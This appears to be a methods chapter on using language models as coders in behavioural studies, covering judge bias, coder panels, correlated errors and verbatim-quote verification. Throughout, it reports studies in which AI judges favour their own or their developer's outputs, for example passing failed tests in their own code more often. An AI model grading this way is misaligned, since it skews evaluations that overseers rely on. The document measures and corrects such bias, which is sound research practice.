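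## Choosing the coders: how a coder's identity changes the scores

Even with a frozen rubric and a full archive, other researchers can repeat a coding only if they use the same coder. Suppose the researchers in the invented study give the same prompt and the same 2,000 replies to coder X, whose labels are the ones reported so far, and to a second coder, Y.

| | Model A | Model B | Average | A minus B |
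|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder X | 30% | 20% | 25% | +10 |
| Coder Y | 26% | 27% | 26.5% | −1 |
| Y minus X | −4 | +7 | +1.5 | −11 |

Averaged over the two models, Y marks only 1.5 points more than X, so the coders hardly differ in severity. If Y had marked about 1.5 points more for each model, its gap between A and B would have been about 10 points, the same as X's. Instead, Y marks 4 points fewer of A's replies and 7 points more of B's, which makes its gap 11 points lower than X's and reverses the ranking.

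Random variation between runs is too small to explain this. At a flip rate of 5%, the difference between two coders' gaps has a standard deviation of only about 1 point. But with 1,000 replies per model, the standard error of the gap itself is about 2 points, so Y's labels suggest that the models are about equal, not that B gives in more.

The researchers cannot tell from the table which coder is right. Let $g$ be the true gap between A and B, and let $e_X$ and $e_Y$ be the errors in the two coders' gaps:

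$$10 = g + e_X, \qquad -1 = g + e_Y, \qquad e_X - e_Y = 11$$

The subtraction cancels the true gap and leaves only the difference between the errors. If $g$ is 10, X is right and Y is 11 points too low. If $g$ is −1, Y is right. If $g$ is 4, X is 6 points too high and Y is 5 too low.

Knowing who made the coders suggests explanations for the difference but doesn't show whether they are correct. A coder may be lenient towards a model from its own developer. This could explain X's low figure for B if B's developer made X, and Y's low figure for A if A's developer made Y. If both explanations are correct, the 11-point difference is the sum of the two preferences. X and Y may also share errors, which would not be visible in the table. If both wrongly mark the same 50 of A's replies, both gaps are 5 points too high but still differ by 11.

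Current models can differ greatly in how severely they score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score the same 300 items on a seven-point scale. On items from other models, Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 3.50 and Mistral Large 3 an average of 6.02. Such differences largely cancel when the same coder scores both subject models, but favouritism towards one of them does not. Most research on favouritism concerns self-preference, where a coder favours its own responses, and family preference, where it favours responses from the same developer's models.

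### Separating preference from quality

A coder that gives its own responses high scores may be scoring them accurately. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models favoured their own responses more, but that much of this preference was for responses that were in fact better. Researchers therefore need to hold quality constant when they measure a coder's preference for its own responses.

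One way to measure whether a coder favors its own responses is to use rubric items that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models write responses and code their own and one another's. They used 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as "no commas", from the benchmark IFEval, and 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench. For each coder, they calculated how often it marked items as passed when the response had failed them. They divided the coder's rate for its own responses by its rate for unrelated models' responses. A coder that is equally lenient toward all responses has a ratio of 1.

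On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues report only two as statistically significant. Some coders had much larger ratios when they judged code. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed in its own code as in unrelated models' code, and 12 times as likely in code by GPT-oss-120B, which is also from OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 for its own code, and Qwen 3 235B had 0.83. GPT-5 was also the most accurate coder, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a coder can have a large ratio and still make few errors.

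A strong model's failures may simply be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often all twelve coders judged it correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 within the three harder groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 5.97 overall and 1.13 in the hardest group, where the interval included 1, but it was higher in the easier groups. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect for some coders.

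They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that no program can check, and took the majority vote of five coders as the reference. After subtracting each coder's average severity, they found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more than the reference did, on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points more, while Llama 4 Maverick gave itself no advantage. Self-preference was stronger on items describing undesirable behaviour, as most behavioural codes do (for example, "gave in to user pressure").

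*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) held the subject model fixed and changed the coder, using four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For 194 prompts, coders from each family compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No coder compared its own responses, so the study measures only family preference. In the table below, support is the share of comparisons that a family's responses won, counting a draw as half a win.

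| Subject family | Support from its own family's coder | Average support from the other coders | Family preference | Own family minus other families, same coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The fourth column compares different coders' scores for the same family's responses, so differences in quality between families don't affect it. By this measure, every family gains between 3.4 and 8.4 points from having its own coder. The last column shows a more obvious measure, how much more support a coder gives its own family than the others, but this partly reflects the quality of the responses. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with quality as the whole panel judged it. It makes Qwen look heavily biased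 and Yi unbiased, although the other coders also rated Qwen's responses highly and Yi's poorly.

In the invented study, this means comparing X's and Y's scores for A's replies and then for B's, as in the bottom row of the first table. We can't tell from X's 10-point gap alone whether X prefers B.

Awuni and colleagues also had two human annotators compare some of the responses. Adding their labels to the analysis did not reduce the family effect, although the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. The estimates don't carry over directly to rubric coding. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger when a coder chose between two responses than when it marked rubric items. Choosing between two responses also added an error unrelated to family, because the coders picked a different winner 55% of the time when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the responses.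 The study counted those pairs as draws, which can hide some family preference.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), compared the ranks that different coders gave the same response. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question and ranked them from best to worst, without being told which model had written each one. On average, coders ranked their own answers 1.22 places above the average rank that the other seven coders gave the same answers. All eight ranked their own answers higher to some degree.

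| Coder | Places higher than other coders ranked its answer | Score above other coders' (0 to 5 scale) | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Whether these five coders seem to favor their own answers depends on the measure used. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but most of the other coders also put Opus's answer first, and it came first in 69% of all rankings. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers below its competitors', but still higher than the other coders ranked them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers three quarters of a point lower than the other coders did, but ranked them more than two places higher. The most likely explanation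 is that Terra scores every answer harshly, but its own less harshly, so it would seem biased against itself if we looked only at its scores.

The effect was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the same models ranked 200 simulated consultations. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments. A model probably applies the same medical judgments when it ranks answers as when it writes them, and those judgments may sometimes be right when the other seven coders are wrong. The study shows that rankings depend on which model does the coding, but it does not establish how accurate each coder's rankings are.

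Human scores can supply that missing standard. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with GPT or Claude models on three tasks, and GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. People then scored a sample without knowing which model had helped. GPT-5's average was 0.33 points above theirs for work done with GPT models (3.85 against 3.52) and 0.16 above for work done with Claude models (3.56 against 3.40), so it was about 0.17 points more lenient towards its own family. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the sample was small and the human raters agreed only weakly with one another, so the result isn't good evidence of no preference either.

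Family preference did not threaten that study's main finding, which concerned whether people's expectations of a model affected the quality of their work. Morabito and colleagues had spread the expectations evenly over both model families, and adding a term for family left the estimates unchanged. Family preference mainly threatens findings about differences between families, such as a comparison of A and B if they came from different developers.

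### The challenge to earlier measurements

Many earlier studies counted how often a coder chose its own response when that response was the worse one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this count mostly measures uncertainty. A model that answers a hard question wrongly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. It will then often choose the wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

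To measure self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues used a control that replaces the coder's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and keeps the question and the competing answer the same. If a coder chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the other model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only 5 percentage points can be self-preference. When they applied this control to four earlier experimental set-ups with 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the original methods remained.

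One of the experiments came from the 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that linked self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own writing. On that paper's news summaries, the effect reversed. On one dataset, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries in 49% of comparisons, but it chose other models' inferior summaries in about 67%. GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another model's judgment.

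An average reduction of 90% still leaves large effects for some coders. On multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 23 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so 19 points more often. Roytburg and colleagues object to studies that had no comparison with other models' equally bad responses, but they do not dispute that self-preference exists.

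This objection mostly doesn't apply to the more recent studies. Pombal and colleagues divide by the coder's error rate on other models' failures, although those failures are not always on the same questions. Awuni and colleagues, like Ansari and colleagues, compare several coders on the same responses, so a question that is hard for every coder doesn't by itself produce a preference. But a coder may still overlook mistakes that it would make itself, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found, and this would distort a comparison between models whether or not it counts as self-preference.

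In the invented study, the researchers can remove much of this problem by putting the correct answer and the user's answer in the prompt. The coder then doesn't need to know the capital of Australia to decide which answer a reply left the user with.

### Hiding the model's name

Researchers can easily remove the subject model's name before coding, but two recent studies disagree about whether this helps. In the medical study, the coders ranked the answers to 200 of the questions twice, once without names and once with each answer labelled by model. Hiding the names did not reduce the coders' self-preference, which averaged 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them.

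Chae and colleagues found almost no self-preference without labels and a clear effect when they added them. Each of the ten models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, rather than writing a response, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections with no indication of which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but the other coders also scored some of those selections highly. After adjustment for selection quality and coder severity, the average advantage was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. It fell to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues excluded two coders that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores.

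They then labelled selections either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The label "your own" produced scores 0.43 points higher than the other label, whoever had made the selection. All ten coders gave higher scores under the "your own" label.

The difference in task could plausibly explain why the results without labels conflict. The medical answers contained each model's wording, layout and reasoning, while the story selections contained only sentences written by others. If coders favour text that resembles their own, only the medical coders had such text to favour. Awuni and colleagues found that coders assigned about twice the probability to each token in their own family's responses as to each token in other families' responses. Allowing for this predictability reduced the family effect in their statistical model by 61%, although they do not claim that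 predictability caused the effect. Pombal and colleagues asked nine coders whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for responses that coders recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. The story selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. A near-zero average can also hide differences between coders. When Chae and colleagues included all ten coders again and let the effect vary by coder, the average effect was not significant, but individual coders' effects had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points. Some coders may have favoured their own selections while others scored theirs lower.

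Differences in wording probably explain the conflicting results on labels better than differences in task do. Chae and colleagues repeated their labelling experiment with research proposals, and the label "your own" still raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. The medical study used model names instead, and a coder may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Terra" as its own name. Model names can also carry a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which three commercial coders tended to score text higher when it was labelled as Claude's and lower when it was labelled as Gemini's.

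Chae and colleagues compared research proposals that had received nearly equal scores in unlabelled coding. This matching removes most of any self-preference that exists without labels, so the comparison cannot show whether coders prefer their own writing when it is unlabelled. A better test would give coders the same written answers unlabelled, labelled with model names, and labelled "your own".

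Until someone runs that test, researchers should hide names from model coders, as they do from human coders, because this takes little effort and prevents one kind of bias. They should also remove sentences in which a model introduces itself, and present each reply as a quotation so that it does not look like the coder's own earlier turn. These steps leave the style of the text intact, so researchers still need to check for bias toward particular models.

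### Using coders from several developers

The simplest way to avoid family preference is to choose a coder whose developer made none of the subject models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving a model family for evaluation alone, but warns that bias may persist because different developers train on much of the same text. A subject model may also have been trained on the coder's own output, and Pombal and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which coders favoured such models. Reserving a family is impossible when a study covers every major developer.

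The alternative is to have a panel of coders from several developers code every reply. Researchers should report the results for each coder before combining them. A reader who sees only the average of X and Y would learn that A gave in 28% of the time and B 23.5%, but not that one coder found a 10-point gap and the other found none. If an important result depends on the coder, the researchers should say so where they state the result.

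The choice of coders affects a panel's outcomes. Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a balanced panel of four model families. When one coder came from the same family as one of the two subject models, the outcome differed from the balanced panel's in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

Researchers can check whether a result depends on one developer's coders by recalculating it without them. Suppose the invented study adds coder Z, whose developer made neither A nor B, and Z marks 28% of A's replies and 23% of B's.

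| Coders included | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 28.0% | 23.3% | +4.7 |
| Without X | 27.0% | 25.0% | +2.0 |
| Without Y | 29.0% | 21.5% | +7.5 |
| Without Z | 28.0% | 23.5% | +4.5 |

A is ahead in every row, but without X the lead is no larger than its standard error of about 2 points. The researchers could report that the direction of the difference stayed the same but that its size was uncertain. *Conduct Under Pressure* left out each developer's coders in turn, and the differences between developers remained.

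Researchers should use a coder's scores for all the models they compare or for none of them, even if the coder works for one model's developer. If they exclude a developer's coders only from that developer's own models, the models have different panels, and differences in the coders' severity affect the gap between models. Suppose two coders both report 30% for A and 20% for B, while a more severe coder from A's developer reports 36% and 26%. All three find a gap of 10 points. If the researchers drop the severe coder for A only, A's average is 30% and B's is 22%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points.

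Leaving coders out matters even more when the panel's vote is the reference for measuring bias, because a coder's own votes help set the standard it is compared with. On HealthBench, GPT-oss-120B had a self-preference ratio of 1.00, which suggests no bias. When Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the reference without the vote of GPT-oss-120B's model family, the ratio rose to at least 1.26.

The evidence for two other remedies is more doubtful. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference fell when they dropped the rubric items on which coders disagreed most. In a behavioural study, those may be the borderline replies that separate A from B, so dropping them could change the finding. The other remedy is to have coders reason at length before they decide. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that this reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent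 effects with their control. In the tests by Pombal and colleagues, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, while its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

### Votes, discussion and errors that coders share

A majority vote corrects a coder's mistakes only when most of the others don't make them too. Suppose five coders each label 20% of replies wrongly. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same reply, which happens 5.8% of the time:

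$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.058$$

Now suppose that 10% of the replies mislead all five coders. To keep each coder's total error rate at 20%, let each err independently on one in nine of the other replies. The majority is wrong on every misleading reply and on 1.2% of the rest:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.012 = 0.11$$

Each of the five coders is as accurate as before, but their vote is wrong 11% of the time instead of 5.8%. Three independent coders with the same accuracy would do slightly better, at 10.4%. Adding more coders with the same weakness cannot bring the panel's error rate below 10%, because they would also mislabel the misleading replies.

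Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence of shared errors. They selected rubric items that every subject model had failed, so "failed" was the only correct label. If five coders made independent mistakes on these items, they would agree no more than chance. Instead, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 on only 60 IFEval items and 0.15 on 1,850 LiveCodeBench items, because the coders were wrongly passing the same items. Awuni and colleagues also cite a paper by Kohli whose title, "Nine judges, two effective votes", describes the loss of independent votes.

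Voting reduces self-preference, but it can leave a comparison badly uneven. For GPT-5's code, the majority vote of five coders from different developers lowered the ratio from 20 to 4.2, so the panel was still about four times as likely to wrongly pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. For Gemma 3 27B's code, the ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.41, so the panel wrongly passed Gemma's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models. A ranking that included both models would be biased toward GPT-5 and against Gemma.

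Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to accurate coders and, to a lesser extent, to a mix of families. Their regression does not support this. It predicts the average self-preference of the individual members, not that of their combined vote, and on IFEval both higher accuracy and more families were associated with more self-preference. There are good reasons to use coders from several developers, but this regression does not show that a more varied panel votes with less bias.

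Shared errors are most dangerous when they affect only one subject model. If A's polite openings mislead five coders from five developers, as they misled the single coder in an earlier example, each will report 30% for A and 20% for B, although the true rate for both is 20%. All five coders will give the same results, leaving out any developer's coder won't change them, and the vote will be unanimous. To discover the error, the researchers need people to read and label some of A's replies.

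Researchers can also let the coders discuss disputed replies and vote again. This may help if one coder points to a sentence that another overlooked, but a persuasive wrong argument can spread in the same way. Once the coders have seen one another's reasons, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. As with Han and Kim's rubric repair, the coders may agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. Researchers should therefore keep the labels from before the discussion, use those to calculate agreement between coders, and compare both sets with human labels to see whether the discussion made the coding more accurate.

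## Requiring a verbatim quote for every code

The label "user's answer" doesn't show which words in the reply led to it, whether one coder or a panel of five assigns it. Researchers can count a code only if the coder quotes, word for word, the passage of the response that supports it. In the invented study, the coder would return "user's answer" with the quote "Sorry, you're correct, it's Sydney."

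Anyone can check a label that comes with a verbatim quote by looking for the quote in the reply. Requiring quotes should also discourage a coder from inventing behaviour or inferring it from a reply's general tone, since a program can detect a quote that isn't in the reply. Quotes can also speed up human review. Reading all 500 replies that the coder marked would take about 17 hours at two minutes each, but only about four hours if the reviewer reads just the quote and the sentences around it, at 30 seconds each. But the coder then chooses what the reviewer sees, so it is safer to show the whole reply with the quote highlighted. The people who label the validation subsample shouldn't see the quotes, because a quote reveals the coder's verdict.

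The rubric should require the shortest passage that would convince a reader by itself, copied with its punctuation and formatting. "Sorry, you're correct" is not enough to support the code "user's answer", because the reply might go on to defend Canberra as the answer, so the quote has to contain the answer itself. If the output format puts the quote before the value, the coder has to look for evidence before choosing a value. The rubric should also allow "none" in place of a quote, or the coder may produce a passage for every reply, even when nothing in it supports the code.

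### The quote check

The quote check is a program that searches the response for the coder's quote. It needs the conversation split into turns, each labeled with who wrote it.

1. Take only the turn under review, which in the invented study is the model's reply to the user's objection.
2. Strip the formatting from the turn and the quote: the symbols for bold type, headings, bullets, tables and links. Keep a map from each remaining character to its place in the original.
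3. Normalise both texts. Put special characters into one standard encoding, turn curly quotation marks and long dashes into plain ones, reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and ignore capitals.
4. Search for the whole quote.
5. If that fails, search for a near match. If the quote contains an ellipsis, look for its pieces in their original order. Otherwise, find the stretch of text that needs the fewest single-character changes to become the quote, and accept it if the changes stay below a limit, such as 3% of the quote's length.
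6. Record the type of match and its position in the original turn. If the passage occurs more than once, record every position.
7. If both searches fail, reject the quote and run the coder once more. If the second quote also fails, withhold the label and send the reply to a person.

A quote that nearly matches a reply can still reverse its meaning. Suppose a reply contains "I can't agree that the capital of Australia is Sydney rather than Canberra", and the coder's quote has "can" instead of "can't". The texts differ by two characters, which is within the 3% limit. A person should look at every near match that adds or drops a negation, a number or a name.

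Quotes with ellipses are riskier still. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rules much like steps 3 and 5 to check quotes that models had copied from clinical guidelines. They accepted a quote with an ellipsis if at least two pieces of ten or more characters appeared in the source in the right order, and they ignored shorter pieces. That rule would accept "You're right … the capital is … Sydney" as a quote from the reply "You're right to ask, but the capital is Canberra, not Sydney." The simplest solution is a prompt that forbids ellipses in quotes.

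### How the matching rule changes the failure rate

For TenetBench, Anichkov and colleagues had a coder read models' answers to requests that would breach a clause of a professional code. When it found a breach, it copied out the offending passage. The quote check covered 1,343 verdicts that an answer had breached a prohibition. Before the main run, the team declared that a word-for-word search should find at least 95% of the quotes.

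| Matching rule | Quotes found | Share found | Share not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 837 | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| Also ignoring markdown | 1,125 | 83.8% | 16.2% |
| Also accepting shortened or reordered quotes | 1,258 | 93.7% | 6.3% |

The quotes are the same in every row, but the failure rate falls from 37.7% to 6.3% as the matching rule loosens. Most of the strict failures come from formatting. The search missed 288 quotes that were in the answers because the coder had left out the markdown symbols for bold type and headings. The coder had shortened or reordered another 133. Only 85 quotes did not occur in the answer at all. Those verdicts may still be correct, since a coder can paraphrase a real breach, but nobody can confirm them from the quotes.

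Researchers have to set the rule for matching quotes beforehand, because otherwise they could choose the result by choosing the rule. Under the widest rule, the full set falls just short of the 95% threshold, but the 1,120 verdicts in the published part of the data pass with 95.1%. Anichkov and colleagues report that the check missed its threshold under the rule they had declared, and they also give the more generous figures.

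A strict matching rule can also distort a comparison between subject models. Suppose the coder applies a code to 300 of model A's 1,000 replies and 200 of model B's 1,000, but leaves the markdown out of its quotes. A uses far more bold type and lists than B, so a word-for-word search fails on 60 of A's coded replies and 10 of B's. If the researchers discard those labels, the rates fall from 30% and 20% to 24% and 19%. The gap shrinks from ten points to five, although every quote was genuine. Removing the markdown from both the quotes and the replies before the search prevents this.

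The markdown problem would have been easy to fix, but Anichkov and colleagues had ruled out changing the coder. They define the coder as a model, a prompt template and a list of the 17 fields that fill the template, and they froze all three before the main run. Their only test before the freeze used eleven made-up cases with known verdicts. The coder judged these 110 times and never cleared a breach or called one unclear. Freezing the coder before any human labels exist prevents anyone from tuning it to agree with those labels. They acknowledge that a fault in the prompt then lasts to the end of the study. The quote check needs no human labels, so researchers can run it on the pilot responses and fix the instructions before freezing the coder.

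### Whether a genuine quote is the right evidence

After a program confirms that a quote exists, researchers still need to check whether it comes from the right speaker and turn, whether it supports the code, and whether the rest of the response contradicts it.

The program searches only the turn under review, which largely settles who wrote the passage. Without that restriction, the coder could cite the user's own "It's Sydney" as evidence that the model gave in. But a reply may repeat the user's words to reject them, as in "You say the capital is Sydney, but it's Canberra." The model's turn then contains "the capital is Sydney" even though the model isn't asserting it. In an agent's transcript, the program also has to separate the agent's own words from the files and web pages the agent has read.

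Deciding whether a quote supports a code requires a judgement about meaning, so a high pass rate on the quote check is weak evidence of support. Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions with relevant guideline sections and told them to attach a verbatim quote to every claim. A program checked whether the quotes were verbatim, and DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether those that passed fully supported each claim. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 cases without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. It agreed with them (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85).

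| Model | Quotes that match exactly | Quotes that match under the relaxed rules | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |

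Claude Opus 5 copied every quote correctly, but its quotes fully supported only 37% of its claims, and about 43% in two repeat runs. Nearly all the other quoted claims had partial support. For example, Opus recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote recommended aspirin without saying when to start. Opus had mostly chosen its quotes badly rather than invented claims. When DeepSeek searched the sections Opus had read, it found enough further evidence to raise the share of supported claims to 85%.

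We can't predict results for rubric coding from the 37% figure, because the clinical claims were often long sentences containing several details, and support fell as they got longer, whereas a code has one fixed definition. But when a code has several conditions, a quote may still support only some of them. "Gave in to user pressure" requires that the model first gave the correct answer and then adopted the user's, and a quote from the second reply shows only the second part. In the invented study, the choice of questions guarantees the first part. In a study without that guarantee, the coder should supply a quote for each condition. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to support every point of a claim helped most of them somewhat.

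Researchers could ask another model to check whether each quote supports its code, but it may accept a quote merely because it is on topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, altered some of them, and asked models whether the cited text supported the statement. If a citation named a page, Verma gave the models only that page. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, fourteen model configurations caught 93 to 100% of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs, often accepting a wrong page because it discussed the same legal topic. A few of those pages may have supported the statement, since three legal analysts agreed with the assumed labels on only 84 to 88% of a small sample.

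Legal arguments often proceed by analogy, and a page of a judgment is longer than most quotes, so these percentages shouldn't carry over to short replies, though the same kind of error probably occurs there. For example, a checking model might accept "You make a good point about Sydney" as evidence that a reply gave in, because it sounds like giving in, although it concedes nothing about the capital. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving the checker sentences from elsewhere in the same replies and counting how many it accepts as evidence.

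A coder can also quote a suitable passage but judge it by its own idea of bad behaviour instead of the rubric. To test for this, Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that the coder had judged to be breaches and had it judge them again under a clause from another profession's code. It withdrew 91.3% of its verdicts (95% interval 87.6 to 94.0%), above the 80% minimum they had set before this run. With another clause from the same code it withdrew 68.7%, but a blind reading of 30 of these pairs found that the new clause did apply in nine. Three control runs with the original clause gave identical verdicts, so random variation doesn't explain the change. The test shows that the verdicts depend on the clause, but not that the coder applies it correctly. In the invented study, the researchers could replace the definition of giving in with one for refusing to discuss the topic, and see whether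 the coder withdraws its marks on the same replies.

The TenetBench coder relied partly on hints in its prompt, which contained two descriptions of how each task threatened the clause. Removing them moved a net 6% of 700 verdicts towards "no violation". Where the two versions disagreed on cases with human labels, the labels matched the version with hints 60 times and the version without them 17 times, but the human coders had seen the same hints. Quotes would not reveal this influence, because the quoted passages are genuine with or without the hints. Researchers should leave descriptions of the behaviour they expect out of the coder's prompt.

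### When the rest of the response contradicts the quote

In TenetBench, 551 answers to the conflicting requests contained a warning but no refusal, and 400 of those supplied the prohibited content. A coder that quoted the warning as evidence that the model had respected the code would assign the wrong label, even though the quote was genuine and relevant. Anichkov and colleagues avoid this by recording warnings and breaches separately and applying a fixed rule that a warning never cancels a breach.

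Coders can also fail to act on contrary evidence they have been shown. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims with evidence selected by human annotators, and offered four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting and not enough evidence. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence contained a general refutation and an exception for prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three models chose "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

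On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four more recent models chose "supported" or "refuted" 21 to 48% of the time, even though the prompt told them not to and included three worked examples. Under a neutral prompt, the rates rose to between 59 and 64%. These figures depend on the dataset's labels, and Xu did not complete an independent check of those labels.

The models could often detect the conflict when asked about it. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of those on which they had picked a side correctly. This does not show that they had detected the conflict when they gave the original verdict. In another test, the models broke each claim into parts before giving a verdict. That helped three of the four,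 but it corrected only about half of the wrong verdicts, and the strongest model achieved most of its gain by labelling more evidence as conflicting, including evidence that was one-sided.

Conflicts should be rarer in the invented study than in Xu's material, because a chat reply has one author and a rule such as "the last answer counts" settles many of its contradictions. The tendency to avoid middle values may well carry over, though, which would make "cannot tell" too rare. One precaution is to ask the coder to also quote the passage that counts most strongly against its label, or answer "none". A program can then send every reply with a counter-quote to a person, but it should not overturn the label automatically. When Xu relied on a separate validating model alone, accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 39%.

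### Whether asking for quotes improves the labels

Quotes make labels easier to check, but it is less clear that they make labels more accurate. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested this with RULERS, a system that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. The coder cites passages for its checklist decisions, a program checks the citations, and a final step uses 200 human-scored examples to adjust the scores to the human scale. In one experiment, they removed the citations and the checks but kept the rest. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

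| Texts | With quotes | Without quotes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.708 | 0.683 | 0.024 |
| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.374 | 0.025 |
| English learners' essays | 0.529 | 0.509 | 0.020 |
| Sentences written from data | 0.614 | 0.561 | 0.052 |

Agreement was higher with quotes on all four sets, but three of the differences were smaller than the standard error of the figure without quotes, and the fourth was less than twice as large. The experiment also removed the quotes and the program's check together, so it can't show which of them helped. The coder was GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model.

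When Verma told models to check that the cited page supported the claim, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs, but they also rejected more valid citations. Requiring quotes could make a coder stricter in the same way, because some behaviour is hard to quote. For example, "Then I stand corrected" accepts the user's answer without naming Sydney, so a coder that needs the answer in the quote may leave the reply unmarked. If A concedes in this way more often than B, the rule would cause more errors for A than for B. Researchers can test for this by coding 200 random replies with and without the rule and comparing both sets of codes with human labels.

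### Codes for absence

Some codes record an absence, such as "did not warn the user". No passage can prove this, and a coder that has to quote something will copy an irrelevant sentence. The TenetBench check covered only prohibitions, not obligations, which are often breached by omission. For example, a client statement may give only totals where the professional code requires separate items.

Codes for something missing, such as "did not warn", are better computed by a program than assigned by the coder. The coder looks for a warning and either quotes it or writes "none", and the program marks "did not warn" only where the coder wrote "none". If a quote fails the verbatim check, the code stays undecided. The coder can also quote the advice that called for a warning and the sentence that comes closest to one, and explain why that sentence falls short. These quotes give a reviewer a place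 to start checking, but they don't prove that the rest of the response contains no warning.

A coder also needs the whole response to record that something is absent, since a warning might have come in the last sentence. The TenetBench prompt told the coder to answer "unclear" when it found nothing in an answer that was cut off, but a later audit found that the coder had not followed this rule. Of 9,450 verdicts, 126 concerned answers that were cut off, and 123 of those recorded at least one absence. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that ran with half the output limit of the rest of the main panel, wrote 93 of the 126 answers. When Anichkov and colleagues applied the rule afterwards, 9% of the verdicts on that model's answers became unresolved. A program can usually detect from the provider's record that an answer hit its length limit, so researchers needn't rely on the coder to apply this rule.

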